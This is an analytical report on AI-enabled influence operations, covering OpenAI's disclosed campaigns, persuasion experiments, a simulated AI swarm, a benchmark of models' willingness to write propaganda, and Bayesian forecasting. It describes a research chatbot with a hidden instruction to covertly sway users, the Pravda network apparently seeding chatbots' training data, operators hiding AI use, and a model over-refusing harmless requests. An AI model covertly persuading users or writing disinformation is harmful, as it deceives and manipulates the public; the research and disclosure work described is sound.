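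The same model wrote all six tweets from the same prompt at the same time, so none of these factors can explain the difference in views. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably did. The figures mostly support this. The top account had about 725 times as many followers as the bottom one, and its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. The remaining gap could come from more active followers, promotion by X's recommendation system or a better tweet. Six tweets are a small sample, and the operators may have given their best tweet to their biggest account.

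Operation No Bell, the pro-Russian campaign in Africa, followed a similar pattern. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. The campaign did better when it reached the audiences of existing news sites. Investigators found 53 articles online under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a University of Bergen doctorate, and several African news sites had published them. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

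The Fish Food user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, paid publications in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The user's proposals for campaigns in Africa had budgets of up to $600,000 a year, and one of them involved local agents and large public events. ChatGPT had made the writing almost free, so nearly all of that money would have gone towards reaching people.

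### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence of what AI does for a real propagandist comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, including the one about Zelenskyy's yachts. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. On September 20 the wording became original, although facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One DC Weekly article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

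*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after that date, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

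The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. Before the switch, the operators had to copy from outlets that already shared their slant. Afterwards they could take a story from Fox News and have the model rewrite it, using a leaked instruction that called for "a cynical tone" about the American government and NATO. They also used the model to score articles for importance, presumably to decide which ones to rewrite.

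To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers substantially more likely to agree with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Readers found the website equally credible in both periods, and judging by the published statistics, the survey rules out a difference of more than about 5 points on a 100-point scale. AI therefore more than doubled the output with little or no loss of quality.

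Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site along with the software. They also did not report how many people read the site, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The yacht story spread because tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper. AI did not bring the operation new readers, but it made a lost site easier to replace. Investigators exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within months the operators had set up several similar sites posing as newspapers in other American cities.

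The people Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan and India similarly said that AI mainly made propaganda more efficient to produce. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk.

### When people agree to talk to an AI

DC Weekly's articles were one-way messages. AI can also hold conversations, and in experiments it has argued better than people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Extra training and better prompts could make a model over 50% more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145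 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested, and xAI's Grok was the least.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political.

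| Who argued | Shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who had practised against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, since participants could rarely tell whether they were true.

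In an influence operation, an agent that poses as an ordinary person has to type at a human pace, or it will give itself away. At that pace, it loses its advantage over the best human persuaders, but it still matches them and costs far less to run.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies a third time. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional canvassers by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

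### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, because people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Research on AI's harms to public debate has concentrated on predictions. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports published between 2019 and 2024, of which only nine claimed to measure any impact, all of them one-off laboratory studies.

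Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps together. They built a chatbot service with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. They then randomly assigned the users to groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

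The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also asked whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes. The covert campaign shifted the result by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (17 to 25).

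The message often didn't reach the people it was meant to persuade. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them, even though Velez and colleagues were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers added an economic news story to the users' daily digest and suggestions for economic topics to the home page, and by the end 60% had seen basic income mentioned. Correcting for the people who never received the argument roughly doubles the covert effect, to 0.068 standard deviations.

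That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, and the weakness of the message probably explains the rest of the gap. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their views did not shift any further. Users in the covert group were also a little more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

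The gap between 1 point and 21 overstates the difference that would remain on election day, because participants answered the final questions right after the open conversation. If the conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' work, about 3 points would be left after ten months, which is within the confidence interval for the covert campaign's effect. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

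The experiment represents a company that turns its own chatbot against its users. Foreign operatives would have a harder time, since they do not control a chatbot that people already use and trust. But Velez and colleagues kept the covert instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade. A determined company could do more, but would run a greater risk of getting caught.

These results make it possible to estimate how much attention an operation would need. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the researcher Karthik Tadepalli describes experiments before recent American, Canadian and Polish elections in which AI conversations moved voters several times as much as a typical political advertisement. Advertisements move vote choice by about 0.7 points, so suppose a conversation moves it by 3, and that 60% of the effect lasts until the vote. Overturning a lead of 20,000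 votes then takes

10,000 / (0.03 × 0.6) ≈ 560,000 conversations

At 14 minutes each, that is about 130,000 hours of voters' time. Running the AI would cost little by comparison. The operation's problem would be finding half a million people in the right place willing to discuss politics at length with a stranger or a chatbot.

### The case that the fears are overblown

Many researchers think this bottleneck will remain. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that false stories were already cheap and plentiful, so making more of them would change little. They argued that demand limits misinformation, since most people see little of it and those who consume a lot are usually looking for it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion after examining 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024. Half were not intended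 to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The persuasion experiments have since weakened one version of the argument, that AI would be no better than existing methods at changing minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the models have become very good at persuasion but argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably does not out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but adds that its persuasive abilities are surprisingly hard to measure.

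Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working, and we do not. That absence is good evidence against very large effects, because a tool that moved a whole electorate by 20 points would be impossible to miss. It is much weaker evidence against an effect of half a point in a few close races.

### The case that agents could supply the audience

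In 2026 Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argued in *Science* that AI could remove the limit on distribution too. Their concern was malicious AI swarms, groups of AI agents that keep stable identities over time and work towards a shared goal. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator that Schroeder and Kunst helped develop, explains the reasoning. Older bots repeated themselves and could not hold a conversation. Human operators could, but they were slow and expensive, and a few people could not pass for thousands over many months.

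An AI agent with a memory and a social media account can slowly build an audience. It can join a group for gardeners or football fans, answer questions, remember the people it befriends, and only later bring up politics. A thousand such agents, each writing in its own voice, could make a fringe opinion look widely held, and real people might then repeat it. The agents would also learn which messages worked and adjust. If all this is right, distribution is a kind of labour that AI can do cheaply.

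The two sides therefore disagree about whether patient work can create an audience, and the known cases are ambiguous. The commercial service with 100 patient personas worked in much this way, but Anthropic stopped it before its results were clear. In Fish Food, the most successful tweet came from an account that already had a very large following. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can require proof of identity to open an account, and will probably require more of it as AI improves. Attention is also limited, so if several governments run swarms, they will compete with one another and with everyone else, and additional personas will have less effect than the first ones.

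### A simulated campaign

Olejnik and colleagues used IO Factory to run whole campaigns on a simulated social network. In the main tests, language models played 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 covert operators. A language model acting as manager gave the operators private guidance and revised it during the campaign. The researchers paired each test with a matching run without operators and repeated each pair 13 times.

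The agents completed every stage, from researching the audience to adapting the message, and about half of the ordinary users had an interaction involving an operator. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in Russia rose 0.13 points more than in the runs without operators, and support for eating insects rose by the same amount. In a separate campaign against public institutions, trust in them fell 0.34 points more.

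These figures are not evidence that a swarm would persuade real people, as Olejnik and colleagues emphasise. Whenever a simulated user saw a post, another language model rated its persuasiveness. A fixed formula multiplied this rating by the user's trust in the source and several other factors to adjust the user's opinion. The simulation therefore assumes that relevant and persuasive posts change minds, which is one of the points in dispute.

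The simulation also assumes that the operation controls one account in eleven. On a platform with 50 million real users in the target country, that proportion would mean 5 million fake accounts, while the Chinese bot farm that X announced in August 2026 had about 200,000. Even with that advantage, the simulated users passed on little of the campaign's material. The swarm argument depends on real people spreading the message further, and the simulation gives little support for that.

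The simulation by Olejnik and colleagues does show that one model can plan and run every stage of a campaign without human operators. They used Gemma 4 31B, which Google lets anyone download and run on their own computers.

### Finding a model that will help

Some AI companies train their models to refuse requests for propaganda. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, tested how well this works. Every week they collect new claims from media and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, select 50 harmful ones that fact-checks have not found to be true, and ask 17 models to write social media content promoting them. Each request has four versions, ranging from a plain instruction to one that casts the model as an influencer or campaigner. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse.

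The scores ranged from 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored between about 46% and 56%. Mistral's small models embellished more than 60% of the claims, and one added an accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons. Gemma 4 31B, the model that ran the simulated campaigns, complied with the request 78% of the time.

Some of the high scores come from general caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed to write a straightforward post for about 30% of harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages.

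An operator needs only one willing model, so the lowest scores matter more than the average. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the Takaichi campaign, and refusals do not make propaganda scarce. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, because those who think the fears are overblown never believed that content was the limit, and those who fear swarms assume that operators will have capable models. Quelle and colleagues measured models' willingness to write propaganda, not how many people would read or believe it.

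### Content written for machines to read

One way that publishing more content may also spread it further is through AI chatbots. Quelle and colleagues describe the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers think its purpose is to get Russian claims into chatbots' training data and answers. The systems that collect text for AI models can take in millions of articles, far more than a person could read, so publishing ten times as many could make a real difference to an operation aimed at those systems.

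Velez and colleagues suggest that feeding biased sources to a chatbot could have a larger effect than the hidden instruction they tested. A user who asks about a candidate has already chosen the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for the candidate to come up. The false accusation against James Talarico may be an early example of this tactic, since chatbots repeated it.

For now, few people ask chatbots about candidates. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The people who discuss politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are the hardest to change. But if more voters start to ask chatbots about candidates, an operation that has filled the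 web with its articles will not need followers of its own to reach them.

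## Estimating how fast attackers learn

An operator whose campaign fails to find an audience can try another way of reaching one, so how well past failures predict the next few years depends partly on how quickly operators improve. A learning curve describes how the cost or success rate of an attempt changes as operators gain experience. If the curve is flat, future attempts will go much like past ones, but if it is steep, operators who have failed every time so far may be about to succeed.

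### How much thirty failures reveal

Suppose investigators have recorded 30 attempts to plant a false story in a national newspaper, and all 30 failed. Perhaps operators never improve, and every attempt has a 1% chance of success. Or perhaps they learn, and the chance is 1% for each of the first ten attempts, 2% for each of the next ten and 4% for each of the last ten. The probability of 30 failures in a row is then

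without learning: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

with learning: 0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 49%

The likelihood ratio is about two-thirds, so a forecaster who initially gave learning a 50% probability would now give it 40%. That is a small change for 30 cases, and the two possibilities imply very different futures. If the chance of success doubles again, to 8%, the next ten attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one success, compared with about 10% without learning.

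The next table continues the example, with the success rate doubling after every ten attempts.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Probability with learning | Probability at a constant 1% | Belief in learning, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 74% | 82% | 47% |
| 30 | 49% | 74% | 40% |
| 40 | 21% | 67% | 24% |
| 50 | 4% | 61% | 6% |

Failures become strong evidence against learning only after 40 or 50 attempts, because an operator who was learning would be succeeding about one time in twelve by the 40th attempt and one time in six by the 50th. Slower learning is even harder to rule out. If the success rate rose from 1% in the first ten attempts to 1.2% in the next ten and 1.5% in the ten after that, 30 straight failures would be 0.93 times as likely as if the rate had stayed at 1%.

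The same failures are stronger evidence against a sudden improvement. If AI had raised the success rate to 4% from the first attempt onward, the chance of thirty straight failures would be 29%, and a forecaster who gave that claim a 50% probability beforehand would lower it to 28%. The forecaster can therefore be fairly doubtful that AI has already made operators four times as likely to succeed, but remain unsure whether they are steadily improving.

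All of this assumes that experience accumulates. If 30 newcomers each tried only once, none of them would have got past the 1% stage, and their failures would be equally likely whether or not practice helps. A forecaster needs to know how many attempts each operator made and whether operators pass on what they learn.

Partial results can reveal improvement earlier. If an operator's first story appears on one small blog, the second in a regional paper and the third in a national paper that retracts it within the hour, all three may have failed, but each got further than the one before.

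### What an operator needs in order to learn

Operators learn from a failure only if they find out what went wrong, remember it until the next attempt and have a reason to do better.

Operators can see view counts within hours, and they soon notice when a platform suspends an account. They get almost no feedback on persuasion, because they would need samples as large as researchers need to detect a small shift in votes. Operators will therefore probably get better at avoiding detection and finding an audience long before they get better at changing minds.

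The prompts that OpenAI described in February 2026 include several quick corrections of this kind. The user behind No Bell, the pro-Russian campaign in Africa, sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from a manager, with edits and detailed comments on the articles. The same user asked ChatGPT to write without em dashes, apparently to hide the use of AI. Somebody removed the dashes from one article before it appeared on a Ghanaian news site without replacing them, which garbled the text.

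The Chinese team behind the campaign against American data centres had a more systematic plan. In a work report that OpenAI obtained from its ChatGPT use, the team proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid advertisements, repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook suspended the first ones. Repeated testing is a sensible way to learn, but the plan is not evidence that the team ran any tests, and its posts on X found almost no audience. The operators who attacked Sanae Takaichi also gained practically no viewers, even after rewording their hashtag.

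Operators usually keep what they learned before a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) exposed STORM-2035, a likely Iranian operation, in August 2024, and its *STORM-2035* (2025) described the operation at work again ten months later. Stop News, apparently run by a Russian marketing company, also came back within a year of its exposure. By then, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), its operators were using other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a growing number of operators used several models. One AI company therefore sees only part of what operators have tried, and may miss the attempts that taught them most.

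Operators often have no reason to get better at influencing people. If a client counts posts, the operator will get better at posting instead. Operation Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and harassed the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its article about him. A ChatGPT user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI linked to a for-hire business, uploaded the instructions for running the operation. Every fake account had to post 20 times a day, and the user had to send daily progress updates. Typical posts on the operation's Facebook pages received fewer than ten likes, comments and shares, and OpenAI concluded that the activity seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement.

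### OpenAI's cases in order of publication

OpenAI has rated most of the operations it exposed on the Breakout Scale, so its publications are the longest series of comparable ratings of AI-enabled campaigns. The series begins with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The technology news site The Decoder reported that none of the operations in it rose above Category Two.

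| Published | Operation and likely origin | What it did | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several, including Bad Grammar (Russia) and Spamouflage (China) | Posted comments and articles, and replied to its own posts | None above Two |
| August 2024 | STORM-2035 (Iran) | Wrote about the US presidential campaign and other topics | Low end of Two |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035 again | Posted short comments on X | One |
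| February 2026 | Trolling Stone (several countries) | Placed articles on regional Argentine news sites | Low end of Four |
| February 2026 | No Bell (Russia) | Placed articles on African news sites | Low end of Four |
| February 2026 | Fish Food (Russia) | Supplied posts to accounts on X and Telegram | Top of Three |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Blamed data centres for electricity prices | No separate rating; no meaningful spread |
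| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | Posted cartoons and comments against US tariffs | One |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promoted a false think tank | Low end of Three |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Placed nearly 100 articles under invented names and posted comments | Four for the articles, Two for the comments |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | Ran a research centre in Latin America as a front | Five |

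The highest rating rose from Two in 2024 to Five in October 2026. The last three operations also took far more preparation than the comment networks of 2024.

The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community and gave an address in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the site were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name attached. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but an article on the site called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Social media posts promoting the institute typically got few views, though some related Telegram channels had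 between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI thought the institute itself, which its owners could have built up over time, mattered more than the audience it had reached.

Dark Clark went further by placing real people inside its front. Russian operators used an invented woman called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who did original research without knowing who employed them. The operators also forged documents. In May 2026, by their own account, they posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory many Poles resent. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian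 ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. This coverage is probably why OpenAI gave the operation a Category Five rating, its first.

### How Bogus Bylines got past editors

Bogus Bylines is the clearest example of how AI might help an operator learn faster. Its operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American freelancers, and gave several of them biographies and social media profiles. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that they gave ChatGPT a draft article and a particular outlet's submission guidelines and asked how well the two matched. ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote the email to the editor.

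One of the articles, a column about the war with Iran by "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher received the column through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. He found it thoughtful, trusted PeaceVoice and did not check who Hoskins was. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that several outlets shared the articles on their own social media pages, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators thus reached audiences that would have taken them years to build.

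Writers usually learn what editors want by having work rejected. A language model can follow the conventions of an opinion column, so an operator who uses one can avoid many of those rejections from the start. Darren Linvill, who studied Storm-1516, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

It is less clear that the operators improved over time. Their first article appeared in July 2025, and the pace picked up in March 2026. They may have become better at pitching by then, but a war between Iran, Israel and the United States had just broken out, and editors had more use for articles about it. OpenAI counted the published articles, but measuring improvement would also require counting the rejections, to calculate the share of pitches that editors accepted each month.

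The operators were hard to stop. Meta had already found the name "Michael Harrison", one of the seven, when it shut down an Iranian campaign in March 2026. OpenAI had banned all the ChatGPT accounts by August, yet the latest article appeared in October. An editor may have held that article for two months, or the operators may have continued without ChatGPT.

### Why the rising ratings are not a learning curve

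The table is not good evidence of learning, because the attempts came from different groups, namely Iranian contractors, Russian propagandists and Chinese technology companies. Nothing indicates that the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines studied No Bell. STORM-2035 is the only operator with two ratings, and its rating fell from the low end of Category Two to Category One. Two ratings are too few to establish a decline, but they don't show improvement.

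The ratings also reflect the method each operation chose. Every operation in Category Four or Five got its material into real news outlets, while those with lower ratings relied mainly on social media accounts. OpenAI found the same pattern among all 30 covert operations it had exposed since early 2024. Placing articles under false names is much older than ChatGPT, and Russian military intelligence was doing it in 2016. OpenAI said the two operations it exposed in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". If more of the people who use this method have started using ChatGPT, the ratings will rise even though nobody has become better at it.

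Dark Clark may be an example. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. If they had written the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might never have noticed them. As AI becomes ordinary office software, AI companies will find experienced teams that were already operating. The kinds of operation that become public also change when companies share more or fewer tips. OpenAI began investigating No Bell, for example, after a tip from Meta.

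The order in which operations are exposed can also mislead. Bogus Bylines published its first article seven months before OpenAI first reported on No Bell, but it looks like a successor because OpenAI exposed it eight months after No Bell. The International Burke Institute's website was registered in February 2025, a year before OpenAI's first report on No Bell.

In May 2024 one could fairly say that no AI-enabled operation OpenAI had found had spread much beyond its own accounts. That generalisation no longer holds, because by October 2026 four of the operations in the table had reached mainstream outlets. A forecaster who still relies on the 2024 record is using out-of-date evidence, whatever caused the change.

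### Reports that mislead the people who pay

Bogus Bylines used two methods at the same time, which allows a cleaner comparison. The same operators, using the same AI model, placed articles that reached Category Four and posted comments that stayed in Category Two. Many of the comments attacked Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Most of the comments received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. An operator who was learning from results would have moved staff from the comments to the articles.

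The operation's internal reports would have encouraged the opposite. According to Iran Journal, its staff counted the views of the posts they had commented on, rather than the attention their comments received. If an operator commented under a television channel's post that 500,000 people saw, and the comment got three likes, the report would record 500,000 views. If the operator commented under a post with a million views the next month, performance would appear to have doubled. OpenAI called the measure misleading, and a manager who believed it would mistake the worse method for the better one.

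Dark Clark's superiors also received bad information, because its operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. If a team reports ten successes but caused only two, its superiors cannot tell which two tactics to repeat and will probably fund all ten. This confusion slows learning, but Dark Clark still reached Category Five, so a forecaster should not assume that an operation with dishonest reports is harmless.

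The best-known evidence of this problem comes from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind much of the Doppelgänger campaign. In September 2024, European news organisations published stories based on its leaked internal records. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that month that such contractors exaggerate their results to their clients, and that alarmed Western coverage helps them do it. A company can show its client an article that calls its campaign dangerous, which is easier than proving that the campaign changed anyone's mind. On this argument, being caught can help a contractor earn money, so it has little reason to learn how to avoid detection.

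Rid's argument is a reason to expect contractors to improve little over time wherever a client abroad pays them by volume and has no independent way to check the results, as in many of the operations in OpenAI's table.

But a contractor that exaggerates to a client may still keep honest figures for its own use, since it has to decide where to put its staff. Leaked sales material would not contain those figures. Clients can also learn by changing contractors. If a ministry stops paying a firm whose posts nobody reads and pays one whose stories foreign politicians repeat, the average campaign will improve even if neither firm does. The ministry needs some way to tell the firms apart, and a planted article is easier to check than a claim about Western opinion, because an official can open the page. This may push money towards the methods that reach Category Four. However, Dark Clark's false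 claims show that an official can open a real news story and still be wrong about who caused it.

Published investigations could help attackers learn faster. When OpenAI reports that an operation's comments drew little attention while its articles reached the mainstream press, it gives whoever funded the operation an independent assessment that the contractor would not have supplied. Investigators still have good reason to publish, because editors need the warning. PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after it learned about Hoskins. Defenders also learn from exposed operations, so an attacker's success rate can fall even as the attacker's skill improves.

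### Comparing campaigns before and after generative AI

Researchers could avoid relying on operators' own figures by comparing operations from before and after language models became common. Cho and Yoon (2026) attempted this in *Amplification to Synthesis*, using posts on Twitter (now X) from the days of two presidential debates, in September 2016 and September 2024. Original posts rose from 59% to 93% of the total, and reposts fell from 40% to almost nothing.

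Cho and Yoon also grouped posts with similar meanings and measured how much their wording overlapped. They used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of words two posts share by the number of distinct words across both, so identical posts score 1 and posts with no words in common score 0. The average score fell from 0.99 in 2016 to 0.27 in 2024, which they consider consistent with a move from copying messages to generating them with AI.

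The two sets of posts are too different to support that reading. The 2016 set contains 1,063 posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The 2024 set contains 132,923 posts about the election from a general collection by the University of Southern California, and ordinary Americans presumably wrote most of them. One 2024 group consists of about 1,370 posts on Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, each in its own words, as they would be in a real conversation.

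The near-perfect overlap in 2016 comes mostly from reposts, which repeat a message word for word. The 2024 collection probably lacks reposts because of how it was made, since people were still reposting constantly on X that year. A fair comparison would need posts from known operations in both periods, and X has not released such a set for 2024.

The study of the propaganda site DC Weekly comes much closer to measuring how fast attackers learn, because it followed one operator before and after the switch to AI. Output rose in a single jump because the operator adopted a new tool, with no sign yet of a learning curve. The articles in the study end two months after the switch, which is too soon to tell whether the operator kept improving.

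## Calculating how far a failure should move a forecast

The corrections for an operation's aim, selection, weak measurement and learning all change the likelihood ratio, so a forecaster can combine them in one calculation. The numbers in the example below are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones, but working through the example shows which numbers matter.

### Forty failures at face value

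Suppose a forecaster gives a prior of 20% to the claim that AI-enabled influence operations can shift national elections, meaning that they can move the margin between the two leading candidates by at least one percentage point. If the claim is true, 5% of attempts succeed. If it is false, 0.5% still succeed, because even a poor method occasionally works on an unusually receptive electorate. Investigators have published reports on 40 operations and know of no successes among them.

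An attempt fails 95% of the time if the claim is true and 99.5% of the time if it is false. For *n* independent failures, the forecaster's odds therefore change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.95 / 0.995)ⁿ

A single failure lowers the forecast only from 20% to about 19%. Forty failures multiply the odds by 0.157, from 0.25 to 0.039, which lowers the forecast to about 4%. That would make the claim very unlikely, but the calculation treats all 40 operations as full tests of it.

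### How forty cases shrink to ten

The effective number of cases is the number of independent, relevant tests that a set of cases provides. It is usually smaller than the number of cases, as in this example.

| Correction | Cases left |
|---|---|
| All published failures | 40 |
| Leave out 12 that did not aim to change votes | 28 |
| Leave out 4 that platforms stopped within days | 24 |
| Give half weight to 8 where a one-point shift could have gone unnoticed | 20 |
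| Halve the total, because successes are half as likely as failures to become public | 10 |

The easiest exclusions to defend are those of operations that had a different aim. Operation Trolling Stone, for example, defended an accused cult leader in Argentina, so its failure does not test whether AI can shift an election. The 4 operations that platforms stopped within days are also excluded, because the claim is about what operations can do and we don't know what these would have achieved if they had continued.

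The correction for weak measurement applies to only 8 of the remaining 24 operations. The other 16 keep their full weight because they had too few viewers to move the margin by a point, however persuasive they were. An operation that had shifted the election would have needed a much larger audience, so nobody would have listed it as an obvious failure. The 8 did reach many people, and analysts called them failures because the favoured candidate lost or the polls did not visibly move. If analysts would have missed a real one-point shift about half the time, two of these failures count about as much as one clear failure.

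The last row assumes that a success is half as likely as a failure to become public. The 20 remaining cases then carry about as much information as 10 cases from a complete record. Ten failures multiply the odds by 0.63, which lowers the forecast from 20% to about 14%.

Even ten may be too many if the cases are not independent. Several published operations often come from the same contractor, using the same methods on the same platform, and they tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this:

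effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of cases from each operator, and *r* is the correlation between the results of an operator's cases, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are always the same. If the ten cases come from two operators with five each, and *r* is 0.25, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 4 × 0.25), or five. The forecast then falls only to about 17%. The rule is rough for events as rare as these, but it keeps a forecaster from counting one contractor's repeats of the same campaign as independent evidence.

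### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the calculation with ten effective cases, which gave 14%, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Lower value | Forecast | Higher value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 10% | 7% | 40% | 30% |
| Success rate if the claim is true | 5% | 2% | 18% | 10% | 8% |
| Success rate if the claim is false | 0.5% | 0.1% | 13% | 1% | 14% |
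| Effective number of cases | 10 | 5 | 17% | 40 | 4% |

The prior affects the final forecast most. The failures cannot determine it, because it represents everything the forecaster knew beforehand, such as the experiments on persuasion and the record of ordinary campaigning. Two people who interpret the 40 cases the same way can therefore reach forecasts of 7% and 30%.

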